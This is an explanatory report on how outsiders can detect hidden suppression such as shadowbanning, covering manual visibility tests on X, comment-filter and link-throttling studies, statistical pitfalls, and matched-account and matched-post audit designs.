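# Detecting hidden algorithmic suppression from outside a platform

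## What hidden suppression is and why it is hard to see from outside

Hidden suppression is when a platform shows something to fewer people, or gives someone worse service, without telling the person affected. For example, a company that sells access to an AI model might secretly serve some customers a weaker one. On social media, hidden suppression is usually called shadowbanning. The platform leaves an account and its posts in place but shows them to fewer people without telling the owner. People who suspect a shadowban cannot read the platform's code or logs, so they have to rely on search pages, comment threads, view counts and what their friends see.

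Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, a legal study of European platform rules, traces the term "shadow banning" to web forums, where moderators let a banned user keep posting but hid the posts from everyone else. Users can notice a total ban like this because every view, like and reply stops at once, and they can confirm it by logging out or asking a friend to look. The practices now called shadow banning are mostly partial. The post still gets some views, so its author sees no obvious sign of suppression. Most complaints about moderation concern why a platform acted against a post, but Leerssen observes that in these cases the author does not know whether it acted at all.

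### Forms on social platforms

A platform can hide an account in one place while treating it normally everywhere else. The main forms are these:

- The search box stops suggesting an account's name as people type it. Engadget's *Twitter again says it doesn't 'shadow ban'* (2018) covers a dispute of this kind, over conservative politicians whose names Twitter's search box failed to fill in.
- Search results omit an account's posts, or all posts on some term. Tumblr once let users tag pictures "#porn" and returned nothing to anyone who searched for the tag, as Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, recounts.
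- Replies sink to the bottom of a conversation, behind a prompt to show more, or disappear for everyone except their author.
- Comments pass through a filter that leaves them visible to the commenter alone. In the tests behind The Markup's *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024), reporters posted ten spam-like comments from accounts they had created. Eight of the ten never appeared to any other account, and Instagram notified nobody.
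- Feeds and recommendations rank a post lower, so that fewer people come across it. This is demotion.
- Links to certain sites open slowly, because the platform routes clicks through its own servers and holds some of them back.

Demotion is the hardest of these to identify because of how recommendation works. YouTube's engineers describe software that first gathers a few hundred candidate videos for a given viewer, then ranks them. Gillespie points out that a platform can intervene at either step. If it drops a video from the candidates, the viewer won't find it by scrolling. If it only lowers the video's score, the video may still rank high for a viewer whose history matches it closely. The platform can also do either for only some viewers, based on their age, region or search history, so an outsider who checks from a single account could find nothing wrong.

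### Denials, reasons and complaints

In July 2018 President Donald Trump accused Twitter of "shadow banning" prominent Republicans. *Shadow banning* (Greenberg, 2018) examined the charge for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Two Twitter executives, Vijaya Gadde and Kayvon Beykpour, replied in a post that the blog entry *Twitter and Shadow Banning* (2018) quotes at length. They defined the practice as deliberately making content "undiscoverable to everyone except the person who posted it", without that person's knowledge, and said that Twitter did not do it. They also said that Twitter ranked tweets and search results and acted against "bad-faith actors", and that users might have to visit a profile to find some tweets from accounts they followed. One reader commented under the entry that nobody had accused Twitter of making posts totally invisible, which would be too easy to prove.

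The reader had a point, because removal from search, demotion and buried replies all fall outside Twitter's definition. The company could truthfully deny shadowbanning and still do most of what its critics had in mind. Greenberg's definition, any practice that limits someone's reach, is too broad, since a ranked feed limits the reach of every post that is not at the top. Much of the argument since 2018 has been about what the word means. X, as Twitter has been called since 2023, still says on a help page that "we don't shadow ban! Ever", and adds that it does rank posts. However, *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024), a study of view counts on the platform, reports that X began to acknowledge reduced visibility in its terms of service in 2024.

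Platforms defend the practice more openly under other names. Facebook in 2018 and YouTube in 2019 announced that they would reduce the spread of "borderline" content, meaning posts that come close to breaking the rules without doing so. Mark Zuckerberg argued that people engage more with a post the closer it gets to the line, wherever the company draws it, so moving the line would achieve nothing. Gillespie, who spoke informally with a dozen or more employees of five platforms, also heard less high-minded reasons, including that demotion attracts less political anger than removal.

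None of that explains why a platform should keep an individual decision secret. The usual explanation is that a spammer who learns of a penalty can open a new account, or use the notices to work out by trial and error what the filter catches. Thakur, in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"*, written for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, accepts that secrecy can sometimes keep bad actors from exploiting weaknesses in moderation, but wants platforms to publish the circumstances in which they use it. Leerssen suspects that companies overstate the security argument because secrecy also spares them bad press. The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges platforms to give affected users a statement of reasons for moderation decisions, including demotion, with a narrow exemption for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The case for secrecy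 does seem sound for commercial spam, but it is much weaker for a journalist or shopkeeper with one account, who is not going to keep opening new ones.

People across the political spectrum have complained of hidden suppression, including conservatives in the United States, sex workers, LGBT users and climate activists. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2025), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 TikTok users in Britain and found that marginalised users often felt the platform censored posts that broke none of its rules. Hundreds of Instagram users said the same of their posts supporting Palestine after October 2023. In January 2026, American TikTok users complained that political posts were being suppressed, and the company blamed a technical fault. That July, SFLC.in's *Statement on Reports of Shadow Banning* (2026) relayed similar reports from India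 about posts on the Cockroach Janta Party protests and noted that the reasons remained unclear. Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialing it Back*, list earnings and mental health among the things that shadowbanning affects.

### Why a fall in views fits several causes

A post's view count is the number of times the system offers it to somebody multiplied by the share of those offers that people take up. The two are linked, because recommendation systems use early responses to decide how many more offers to make. A drop in views therefore doesn't by itself show that the platform has intervened, although people who complain of suppression typically infer this when, for example, a post gets 400 views instead of the usual 1,000.

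An example with invented numbers makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose a platform offers each new post to 1,000 people, 40% of them watch it, and every view earns the post 1.5 further offers. The first 400 views bring 600 more offers, which bring 240 views, which bring 360 offers, and so on in a shrinking series. With N first offers, a response rate p and k further offers per view, the total number of views is

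Np / (1 − kp), so long as kp is less than 1.

Here that is 400 / 0.4, or 1,000 views. The author's next post gets 400 views, and at least three different sequences of events would produce that number.

| What happened | First offers | Share who watch | Further offers per view | Total offers | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier post, for comparison | 1,000 | 40% | 1.5 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| The platform stops recommending this author's post after the first batch | 1,000 | 40% | 0 | 1,000 | 400 |
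| The platform shrinks the first batch for everyone, or more posts compete for it | 400 | 40% | 1.5 | 1,000 | 400 |
| People find the post less interesting | 1,000 | 25% | 1.5 | 1,600 | 400 |

The author typically sees little beyond the final column. Knowing the total number of offers would help the author recognize a dull post, which would have 1,600, but it would not distinguish a penalty aimed at this author from a change that affected everyone, because both leave the total at 1,000. Feedback also makes an ordinary disappointment look like suppression, because a 37.5% fall in the response rate becomes a 60% fall in views.

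Even the response rate depends partly on whom the platform shows a post to. A platform could suppress a post by showing it to people with no interest in its subject. Few of them would respond, and the figures would resemble those of a dull post. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) acknowledge that their measure of reach mixes the algorithm's distribution with audience behaviour, and that only the platform's logs could separate the two.

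Suppression is hard to detect partly because a post in a ranked feed has no normal reach to compare with. In a feed that lists posts from followed accounts by time, normal reach is roughly the number of followers who open the app soon after the post goes up. Gillespie explains that in a ranked feed, a post's circulation tomorrow depends partly on who happens to see it today, so nobody can know how far it would have travelled without the intervention. Early luck, rival posts, the day's news and the ranking system's current settings all affect the result. On TikTok even the follower count is a loose guide, because most views come from a feed that shows posts to people who do not follow the author.

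An author's own past average is a poor substitute because a few hits can pull it well above what a typical post gets. Authors are also most likely to notice a fall after an unusually good run, when chance alone would produce one. The Markup's reporters charted play counts on Instagram videos from a handful of accounts whose owners said Instagram had shadowbanned them, looking for a change after 7 October 2023. The counts fluctuated widely throughout, and the reporters could not establish a pattern of suppression.

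The company itself does have a rough baseline. Leerssen proposes that regulators define demotion as an adjustment the platform makes to an engagement-based relevance score after calculating it. Staff, unlike outsiders, could look up the score before and after the adjustment. But even they would struggle to calculate how many views were lost because of it, given the feedback.

### How users diagnose themselves

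CDT surveyed American social media users, and Gabriel Nicholas reported the results in 2022. According to MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned*, 9.2% of users believed that a platform had shadowbanned them in the past year. They most often attributed this to their political views (39%), followed by their positions on social issues (29%). Asked what had first made them realise or suspect it, 44% cited falling engagement and 42% said that their profile or posts did not appear when they looked from another account.

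These percentages measure belief, and the questionnaire, CDT (2022), counted people who "had a feeling or suspected" as well as people who said they knew. Respondents could pick up to two answers to the question about first signs, so some may have picked both of the leading ones. With CDT's target of 300 people for this part of the survey, each percentage has a margin of error of five to six points either way, which is too large to tell which of the two answers was more common.

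As evidence of suppression, falling engagement has the same problem as the 400 views. Checking from a second account is a real but narrow test. It can reveal that a comment or profile is missing for that viewer at that moment, but not that the system is recommending a post to fewer strangers.

Some users test one another's suspicions and report back, a practice that Daniel Delmonaco and colleagues call "collaborative algorithm investigation". They surveyed and interviewed users of different races, genders and sexual orientations for their study, which the University of Michigan School of Information's *Shadowbanning* (2024) summarises. Ibrahim and Girmay cite it among the interview research in which users treat a gap in views between comparable posts as definitive proof of suppression. Pooling checks is better than watching one's own numbers, since a friend can see what the author cannot.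 But people who already suspect a shadowban have little reason to run the same checks on accounts that nobody thinks a platform would suppress, and without those checks they cannot tell how often the same oddities appear anyway.

### Outside audits and the statistics behind them

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes five ways to audit online platforms. It borrows the word "audit" from discrimination experiments in which researchers send employers equivalent résumés that differ only in a cue such as the applicant's name. In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself, which requires access and may reveal little because the system's behaviour also depends on its data. In a noninvasive user audit, researchers ask people what they saw, or collect records of it, without changing what anyone does. Memory is unreliable, however, and there is no experiment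 to isolate a cause. A scraping audit sends automated queries and records the public results, but it can't isolate a cause either. A sock puppet audit uses invented accounts, which lets the researcher control how they differ but feeds the platform false data. A crowdsourced audit recruits real people to carry out set tasks. The paper favours this last design, largely because scraping and fake accounts risked breaching American computer-misuse law. All except the code audit are outside audits, meaning that they need no access to the platform's code, logs or staff.

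Whichever design they choose, auditors compare groups and judge whether chance could explain a difference between them. Suppose an auditor compares ten similar accounts, five on each side of a political dispute, and all five on one side get fewer views than any account on the other. The null hypothesis is that an account's side has no bearing on its reach. If that is true, every way of assigning the side labels to the accounts is equally likely. There are 252 ways to split ten accounts into two labelled groups of five, and only two of them put the five least-viewed accounts on the same side. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the null hypothesis is true, is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008. This is different from the probability that the platform isn't suppressing either side.

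Many researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. If a platform isn't suppressing anything, about one test in twenty will still find suppression at that threshold. An auditor who tests twenty unrelated topics on such a platform has a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

With enough data, even a 1% difference in views can produce a tiny p-value, so a small p-value does not mean a large gap. Effect size measures how large the gap is, for instance that the typical account on one side gets 40% of the views of the typical account on the other. It matters more than the p-value when deciding whether the complaint is serious.

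Confounders can also distort a comparison. These are differences between the groups, other than the suspected cause, that affect the outcome. In the ten-account comparison, one side might post in a language that fewer users read, or at hours when fewer are awake. Ibrahim and Girmay faced this problem with TikTok posts about Israel and Palestine, where the side that looked suppressed had larger accounts and posted mostly in Arabic. Collecting more posts of the same kind only produces a smaller p-value for the same mistaken conclusion. An auditor can make the groups alike before measuring anything, as the résumé experiments do, or adjust for the differences afterwards, but adjustment works only for differences that somebody recorded.

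## Testing directly whether an account, post or link is hidden

Outsiders can detect some hidden suppression without knowing a post's normal reach, when the platform has entirely removed something from a place where it should appear. For example, anyone with a second account can check whether a reply appears under a post. These tests don't detect demotion, because a demoted post still opens from its link, comes up in search and stays on its author's profile.

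### Four tests for an account

The best-known checker for Twitter was shadowban.eu, a website where anyone could enter a username and see whether the account failed any of four tests. Its makers published their code, and researchers built larger studies on it. Somebody doing the same by hand should use a second account that has no connection with the suspected one, and first open a recent post from its direct link. If the link doesn't work, the author may have deleted or protected the post, and the other tests will reveal nothing useful. The four tests are as follows:

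1. Type the first letters of the username into the search box, and keep typing until the name is complete. If the account never appears among the suggestions, it has what researchers call a suggestion ban.
2. Search for the exact username, then for the account's posts, by typing "from:" followed by the username. If neither search finds anything, the account has a search ban.
3. Ask the account's owner to reply to somebody else's post, then open that thread from the second account. If the reply is missing, or a notice says it is unavailable and offers no way to see it, the account has a ghost ban.
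4. If the reply is there but only after a click on "show more replies", the platform has lowered it. Researchers call this reply deboosting or downtiering.

A post on X may open from its link but not appear in search. Tweet Archivist, a company that sells tools for searching X, says in its guide that this is evidence of a difference between two observations but not definitive proof of a shadowban.

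### What can fake a failure

A search can miss a normal account for many reasons. The table draws mainly on X's help pages and on Roboin Blog's *Causes and fixes for posts not appearing in X (Twitter) search* (2025), by the developer of a shadowban detection tool.

| Other cause of a failure | Tests affected | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The searcher's settings filter out sensitive posts, or accounts the searcher has blocked or muted | Search | Turn both filters off and search again |
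| The default "Top" tab ranks posts and leaves some out | Search | Use the "Latest" tab, which lists posts by time |
| The search engine splits words unexpectedly, so that "Type-C" finds nothing and "Type C" does | Search by phrase | Search by username |
| The search index has not caught up with a new account or an edited profile | Suggestion, search | Repeat after several days |
| The owner has protected the account or never confirmed an email address | Suggestion, search | Ask the owner to check |
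| A court order or national law makes the account unavailable in one country | All four | Open the profile and look for a legal notice, or ask someone abroad |
| One of the people involved has blocked another | Ghost, reply | Use another account and another thread |
| The request failed, or the platform refused it | All four | Run the same test on an account that nobody suspects |

The last check, searching for an ordinary account, is worth doing every time, because if that search also comes back empty, the problem is with the search or the connection. This precaution matters more for automated checkers than for people, because careless code can treat an error page as an empty list of results. SuperX's *Twitter Shadowban Test*, a current checker, reports such cases separately as "Unable to determine".

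Comparing what each viewer sees narrows the causes further. If a reply is visible to a logged-out visitor but missing for the second account, the likely cause is a block or a setting on the second account. If only the owner can see the reply, the platform is probably hiding it, though this may be due to a fault. X's *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited* mentions replies that become detached from the original post for technical reasons, as well as experiments that limit the reach of certain posts.

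X's safe search mode removes posts that X's systems have marked as potentially sensitive, so a missing post may be a false alarm if it reappears when the searcher turns the filter off. But if X has marked an account as sensitive without telling its owner, everyone who searches with the filter on will miss that account, which is hidden suppression. The tester should therefore search with the filter on and off and record both results.

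Some accounts fail a search test because the platform deliberately removed them under a general rule, without singling out their owners. According to X's *About search rules and restrictions*, the company may automatically remove accounts from search for posting near-identical messages or for aggressively following and unfollowing people. A search test can confirm the removal but can't show which rule the account broke, if any.

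### How many alarms are false

Even an accurate checker produces many false alarms when hidden accounts are rare. Suppose a platform hides 2% of its accounts, and a checker flags all of them but also flags 1% of normal accounts. Out of 10,000 accounts, it flags all 200 hidden ones and 98 of the 9,800 normal ones, so about a third of the 298 flagged accounts are normal.

In general, if b is the share of accounts that the platform hides, d is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is its false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

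bd / (bd + f(1 − b)).

The result depends heavily on b. If the platform hides only 0.5% of accounts, the same checker gives 50 true alarms and about 100 false ones. If it is used only on a group in which 20% are hidden, it gives 2,000 true alarms and 80 false ones. An account that fails the test is therefore more likely to be hidden if there was already good reason to suspect it than if it was picked at random.

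If the errors are random, only about one of the 98 normal accounts that failed would fail a repeat test. Repeating the test does not correct errors that have a persistent cause, such as an unconfirmed email address or a filter that the tester forgot to switch off.

Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan ran three of the four tests on more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020). They argue that the method produces no false positives, because any account it flags was less visible when they tested it. That is a fair claim about visibility, provided the requests worked, but it is less convincing as a claim about punishment, since an account can also be less visible because the search index missed it. They add that their count could be too low, because Twitter may have had other ways of hiding people that nobody knew how to test for.

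### Who failed the tests on Twitter in 2020 and 2021

In *Silenced on social media*, Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) used shadowban.eu to find out how common these bans were among American Twitter users and whom they affected. According to a later poster on the project, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* (Jaidka, Churina and colleagues), the researchers took the tweets that carried a location from a 1% feed of public tweets and drew 30 users from each of 1,607 counties. The sample was spread across the country, but it could only include people who let Twitter attach a location to their tweets.

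The researchers submitted the usernames to shadowban.eu in six runs, five between 12 June and 24 July 2020 and a sixth on 9 June 2021. The first four runs covered 10,107 users and the last two covered 50,000. Many of these accounts had disappeared or had not tweeted recently, and the published analysis covers about 25,000. They counted an account as shadowbanned if it failed any of the four tests.

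Bans were rare. *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2021), an extended abstract, reported that 6.2% of 41,092 existing accounts had failed at least once during the year. The share hidden on any given day was presumably lower. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a normal account will be wrongly flagged at least once. If shadowban.eu wrongly flagged 1% of normal accounts at random in each run, that chance would be 2% for an account tested twice and 5.9% for one tested six times. A good part of the 6.2% could therefore be error. But the failures clustered on particular kinds of account, which random errors would not do.

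The clearest pattern was that accounts resembling bots were much more likely to be hidden. The researchers scored each account with Botometer, which estimates how likely an account is to be a bot on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2021 abstract gives coefficients of about 3 on this score for suggestion, search and ghost bans. It calls the models linear, but coefficients that large cannot be changes in probability. If they are changes in the logarithm of the odds, which seems likely, going from the lowest score to the highest multiplies the odds of a ban by roughly 19 to 26, depending on the type of ban, but roughly halves the odds of lowered replies.

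Verified accounts were far less likely to fail any of the tests. At the time, Twitter gave its verification badge to public figures and organisations whose identity it had confirmed, and did not sell it. The coefficients for these accounts, between −13 and −14.5, are typical of this kind of model when almost nobody in a group is affected. Older accounts also did slightly better in the suggestion and search tests. These results fit a system that mainly targets spam, but they also mean Twitter was most lenient with people who already had a large audience. The poster raises the concern that this made it easier for verified users to spread misinformation.

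The evidence on what people tweeted is weaker. The 2023 article found that Twitter was more likely to lower the replies of accounts that posted offensive tweets or tweets about politics, whether from the left or the right. However, these effects changed over time. The poster reports that hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM triggered bans in 2020 but no longer did in 2021. The 2021 abstract is also inconsistent about offensive language. Its text lists incivility as a predictor of bans, but its table shows that uncivil accounts failed the search and ghost tests less often than others, and it shows no statistically significant effect on replies.

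Jaidka and colleagues found little evidence that Twitter was more likely to shadowban right-wing accounts after controlling for incivility, bot-like behaviour and the size of an account's network. Because this compares left-wing and right-wing accounts that behave alike, it would not detect a rule against uncivil or bot-like behaviour that happened to affect more accounts on one side.

### Whether the tests still work on X

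All of these figures describe Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, so they don't show how many accounts X hides today. The tool used to produce them, shadowban.eu, no longer works. Gabriel Nicholas called it "recently defunct" in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* in 2022. Jaidka's team had another audit in progress in April 2025.

The search test still works in 2026 for anyone with an account. Tweet Archivist's guide, last reviewed in October 2026, gives instructions for running it by hand, and SuperX's checker automates it by fetching an account's recent posts and checking whether a "from:" search finds them. The "Latest" tab is best for this test because X describes it as unpersonalised, with only a general filter that removes posts from spam accounts, protected accounts and the like. If an active, public account is missing from that tab, the filter has probably removed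 its posts, unless one of the causes in the table applies. The two reply tests can also still be run from a second account, since X still collapses replies it considers abusive or low-quality.

Logged-out comparisons have become much harder. For years, people could view X's public posts without logging in by using Nitter, which is free software. The Next Web's *Nitter is offline after seven years, shut down by cease-and-desist letters* reports that in August 2026 X's lawyers demanded that Nitter's developer and the operators of sites running it shut down. The main site and its best-known offshoot, XCancel, closed, and almost all the other popular copies went offline within days. Tweet Archivist warns that X may block logged-out visitors or show them only part of what is there, so an empty page seen without logging in is now weak evidence that an account or post is hidden.

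The browser extension Shadowban Scanner, made by the developer behind Roboin Blog, was updated in April 2026. According to its description, it can give false positives and false negatives when judging whole accounts, but is almost perfectly accurate at detecting sensitivity flags and age restrictions on single posts. Tweet Archivist mentions another checker but did not verify its results, and advises readers not to treat its labels as proof of a penalty. X now offers some users a monthly report of the labels on their accounts, but Roboin Blog's *I tried X’s official shadowban checker, “Under the hood”* (2026) found that the report does not identify which posts carry them. A careful check by hand, with an ordinary account tested alongside, is still more trustworthy than a one-word result from a website.

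### Comments that only their author can see

Testing a single mechanism is often easier than testing an account, because the auditor can change one thing and watch what happens. In March 2022 the German public broadcasters NDR and WDR and the news programme Tagesschau tested TikTok comments this way. Tagesschau's TikTok staff had noticed that some users could not see comments they had posted. Reporters then created several accounts and posted comments containing 100 words and phrases. Basic Thinking (2022), a German technology site, reports that comments containing 19 of the terms failed to appear in at least three attempts from different accounts.

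The repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation. If TikTok lost 5% of all comments at random, the probability of a given term failing all three times would be about 1 in 8,000. The 81 other terms served as a control by showing that the accounts could generally post.

The blocked terms included the German for "gay", "homosexual" and "National Socialism", as well as "queer", "LGBTQ", "Auschwitz", "porn" and "sex". TAG24's *Is TikTok censoring LGBTQ+ phrases with hidden word filters?* adds that the platform suppressed comments naming common drugs, such as cannabis and heroin, whatever the context. The platform seems to have used a crude word list, which would treat a comment commemorating Auschwitz the same way as one mocking its victims.

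TikTok confirmed that it filtered comments automatically. DW's *TikTok censoring LGBTQ, Nazi terms in Germany* (2022) quotes the company as admitting that the procedure "was not targeted in this case", apparently meaning that the filter was too broad. TikTok later unblocked some of the terms. The filter had also blocked the name of Peng Shuai, the Chinese tennis player who had accused a senior Communist Party official of sexual assault. The company said this was because "Shuai" contains the letters "hua", an Austrian insult for sex workers. This explanation is easy to test, because a filter that matches those three letters anywhere in a word should also stop comments containing "Joshua" or "Chihuahua". If those comments got through, the explanation would be doubtful.

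The Markup used the same approach to test Instagram and found that eight out of ten spam-like comments never appeared to anyone but the commenter. Meta, which owns Instagram, limits automated testing, so the reporters tested by hand, using 82 new accounts and 14 existing ones. They chose what to test after reviewing hundreds of screenshots and videos and interviewing 20 users who believed that Instagram had blocked or demoted their posts. The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) reports that Instagram also deleted captions without notice, suppressed hashtags erratically and in some cases gave users no way to appeal.

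The new accounts are a weakness because platforms tend to distrust them, so Instagram may have hidden a comment because the account was new and not because of what the comment said. Posting an innocuous comment from the same account would help to distinguish the two explanations. The hashtags were erratic, so a tester who looked only once could easily have found nothing wrong. The Markup also found that Instagram heavily demoted non-graphic images of war, but it based that conclusion on comparing how prominently Instagram showed different images, not on whether they appeared at all.

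### Links that open slowly

Timing links gives the cleanest results. X replaces every posted link with a short address at t.co, a domain it controls, and can delay a click there before redirecting it. An outsider can measure the delay with a stopwatch or a few lines of code, and the result does not depend on how many people liked the post or how the ranking system scored it.

In August 2023 a user of the technology forum Hacker News noticed that some links on X were slow. The Washington Post ran its own tests on 15 August and reported in *Elon Musk's X* (2023) a delay of about five seconds on links to The New York Times, Reuters, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Bluesky and Substack. Links to most other sites, including Fox News, YouTube and Mastodon, took a second or less. Musk had publicly attacked or ridiculed many of the affected sites. X began to remove the delays a few hours after the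 story appeared.

Four weeks later, The Markup repeated the measurement more systematically in *Twitter is Still Throttling Competitors’ Links* (2023). Its reporters listed 20 sites that they thought X might slow down, because Musk had criticised them or X had previously blocked or delayed them. For comparison, they picked other sites at random from a pool of 1,924 that included news outlets, charities, companies and other popular domains. They searched X for posts linking to each site, took up to four links per site, and timed how long t.co took to redirect each one. They stopped timing before the page itself loaded, so that a slow-loading page would not count as a delay.

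Links to Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Substack took 2,544 milliseconds on average, compared with 39 milliseconds for the 59 other sites. X had also been suspected of delaying links to the New York Times and Reuters, but it was evidently no longer doing so, because a 2.5-second delay on just one of the 59 sites would have more than doubled their average.

The reporters ruled out the obvious innocent explanations for the delay. They repeated the test every hour for four days, and the delay stayed the same, which excludes a temporary overload. They ran it from computers in New York, Detroit and Los Angeles, which excludes a local network problem. They also tested the same links through Bitly, an independent link-shortening service, which redirected clicks to the four affected sites in under 50 milliseconds. The delay must therefore have arisen at t.co rather than at the sites.

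This is about as strong as outside evidence gets. It does not prove why X did it, although all four sites competed with X. It also does not measure how many readers the sites lost, though a delay of that length probably drove some away. The Markup cites a 2017 Google study that found visitors were 32% more likely to leave a page when its loading time rose from one second to three.

A month later, the reporters found the same delay on links to Patreon, a site where fans pay artists and writers. *Twitter Is Throttling Patreon Links. Creators Say It Undermines Their Livelihood* (The Markup, 2023) reports that every new Patreon link they posted on X was slow to open, while dozens of older ones opened without delay. A test that used only old posts would have missed the delay.

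## Using test accounts that differ in one respect

A second account can reveal that a reply is missing, but not whether the platform would have shown the same reply from someone else. To find out what the platform is reacting to, auditors set up sock puppet accounts that differ in only one respect and compare how the platform treats them. With enough accounts, auditors can also detect demotion, which the visibility tests miss.

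### How the comparison works

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform's feed treats conservatives and liberals differently. The steps are as follows:

1. Create a batch of new accounts with the same age, language and settings.
2. Run them on the same type of device, from the same location and at the same times, since platforms may use any of these to decide what to show.
3. Vary one trait. For example, half the accounts follow conservative politicians and the other half follow equally popular liberal ones.
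4. Record everything the platform shows each account, including its position and the time.
5. Compare the two groups with each other, and also compare accounts within the same group.

The auditor should assign traits to the accounts at random, so that other differences, such as a poor phone connection or an email address the platform treats as suspicious, don't systematically favour one group. The same design works on AI models, using pairs of prompts instead of pairs of accounts.

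Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days. Each pair had one minor's account and one adult's, with the same interests, gender and location. TikTok did not match formal adverts to the minors' interests, a practice European law forbids. But it did match influencers' and brands' promotional videos to them, five to eight times as strongly as it matched formal adverts to the adults' interests. The team collected 7,095 videos from only six accounts, so one unusual account could have affected the result a good deal.

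Test accounts can act as readers or as authors. A reader account scrolls through a feed or runs searches, and the auditor looks for missing content. An author account publishes posts that match another account's posts in everything but the trait under test, and the auditor checks what happens to its posts.

Only author accounts test directly whether a platform suppresses a speaker. If liberal reader accounts rarely see a certain conservative commentator, the platform may be suppressing the commentator's posts, the commentator may have posted little that week, or the ranking system may have predicted, perhaps correctly, that people who follow liberals would scroll past. With author accounts, the auditor controls what each account posts, when, and under what name.

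### Measuring the noise floor

Two identical accounts rarely see exactly the same things. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, an extended version of a 2013 conference paper, worked out how to allow for this on Google and Bing. They found several reasons why the same search might return different results:

- The search engine updates its index between the two searches.
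- Different data centres hold slightly different copies of the index.
- The searches come from different places.
- The company is running an experiment on some of its users.

The researchers removed as much of this noise as they could by having all their accounts search for the same thing at the same moment, through the same data centre and from neighbouring network addresses. To measure the remaining noise, they duplicated one account in each experiment. When they tested gender, for instance, they created a male account, a female account, one marked "other" and a second female account. Any differences between the two female accounts' results had to be noise. Only differences above this noise floor could be due to gender.

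Suppose that twin accounts, which are identical, share 80% of their results, while accounts that differ in one trait share 75%. The twins differ on 20% of results without any difference in the trait, so only the other five percentage points can be due to it, or one result every two pages at ten results per page. An auditor without twins would attribute the full 25% to the trait.

Even those five points could be luck, because some pairs agree more than others. If s is the standard deviation of the overlap from pair to pair, and d is the difference the auditor hopes to detect, the number of pairs needed of each kind is roughly

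n = 2(2.8s / d)².

This gives the test an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists (its statistical power), at the usual 0.05 threshold. If s is ten points and d is five, the auditor needs 63 pairs of twins and 63 pairs that differ, or 252 accounts if no account belongs to two pairs.

Hannák and colleagues first applied the method to real people. They recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, and whenever one of them ran a search, two fresh accounts ran it too. The users' results differed from those of the fresh accounts more often than the fresh accounts' results differed from each other, by 11.7% on Google and 15.8% on Bing. The team then used invented accounts to find out which traits mattered, running 120 searches a day for 30 days. Only being logged in and the location of the user's network address had an effect above the noise floor, which is how much results differ between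 identical accounts. The researchers could measure no effect from age, gender, browser or search history, although comparing one man's results with one woman's without allowing for noise would have shown differences.

The noise floor also depends on what the auditor measures. In a pilot test on Google, the sets of results shown to identical browsers overlapped by 99.8%, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.88, where 1 would mean the same order. This matters for detecting suppression because demotion changes the order of results but may leave the set intact.

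A modern feed is much noisier than a search page. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) compared the hashtags on videos that TikTok recommended to identical accounts. The similarity between two identical accounts averaged about 10%, where 100% means the same hashtags. Even videos within a single account's feed scored only about 20%. Scores for identical accounts ranged from 2% to 28% across the study, so an auditor who tested only one pair could have badly misjudged the normal level of noise. And when the score is already 10%, changing one trait can lower it by at most ten points. It makes more sense to compare overall figures for such a feed, such as the share of videos that favour each party, and to use the spread among identical accounts to judge whether a gap between groups is larger than chance would produce.

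### Posting matched texts on Chinese websites

The best model for an author-side test is an experiment that King, Pan and Roberts (2014) describe in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*. In an earlier study of more than 11 million posts, they had concluded that Chinese censors tolerated criticism of the government but removed posts about protests and other events that might bring crowds onto the streets. However, many Chinese sites hold some posts for review before publishing them, and the earlier study had missed any that were never published.

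To include them, the researchers wrote their own posts. They opened two accounts on each of 100 Chinese social media sites (the three largest Twitter-like services and 97 leading blog sites). In three rounds between April and July 2013, they submitted 1,200 unique posts, all written by hand. Some were about current protests or people who had organised protests before, such as the artist Ai Weiwei, who had just released an album about his imprisonment. Others were about government policies and scandals not linked to any protest, such as fines for driving through yellow lights. For every event, the team wrote posts that supported the government and posts that criticised it.

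The posts had to differ only in topic and in whether they supported or criticised the government, so the researchers removed other differences in advance. The same assistants wrote all four kinds of post, used the same keywords in versions that would be compared, and kept each post between 100 and 200 characters. In each round, an account submitted one post about a protest and one about a policy, supporting the government in one and criticising it in the other. A random draw decided which of the two was supportive, which events they were about, and which went first. The team then checked from computers inside and outside China whether each post appeared and whether it stayed up.

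Censors were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to block or remove a post if it concerned a protest event. Whether the post supported or attacked the government made almost no difference. Supportive posts were censored slightly more in six of the 12 events tested and slightly less in the other six. All but one of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In this report's terms, the sites applied a rule about topics to everybody and did not single out critics.

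The experiment also showed how much the earlier method had missed. Of the 100 sites, 66 held at least some posts for review. Those sites held 40% of all the posts the team submitted, and 63% of the held posts, about a quarter of all submissions, never appeared. The software that chose posts for review seems to have relied on crude keyword lists. If anything, it held supportive posts slightly more often than critical ones, and human censors then corrected its choices.

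These results concern blocking and deletion, and the sites typically told users when their posts were under review, so much of this suppression was not hidden. The researchers also varied what the posts said, not who posted them. To test whether a platform penalises a particular kind of person, an auditor would post equivalent texts from accounts with different identities.

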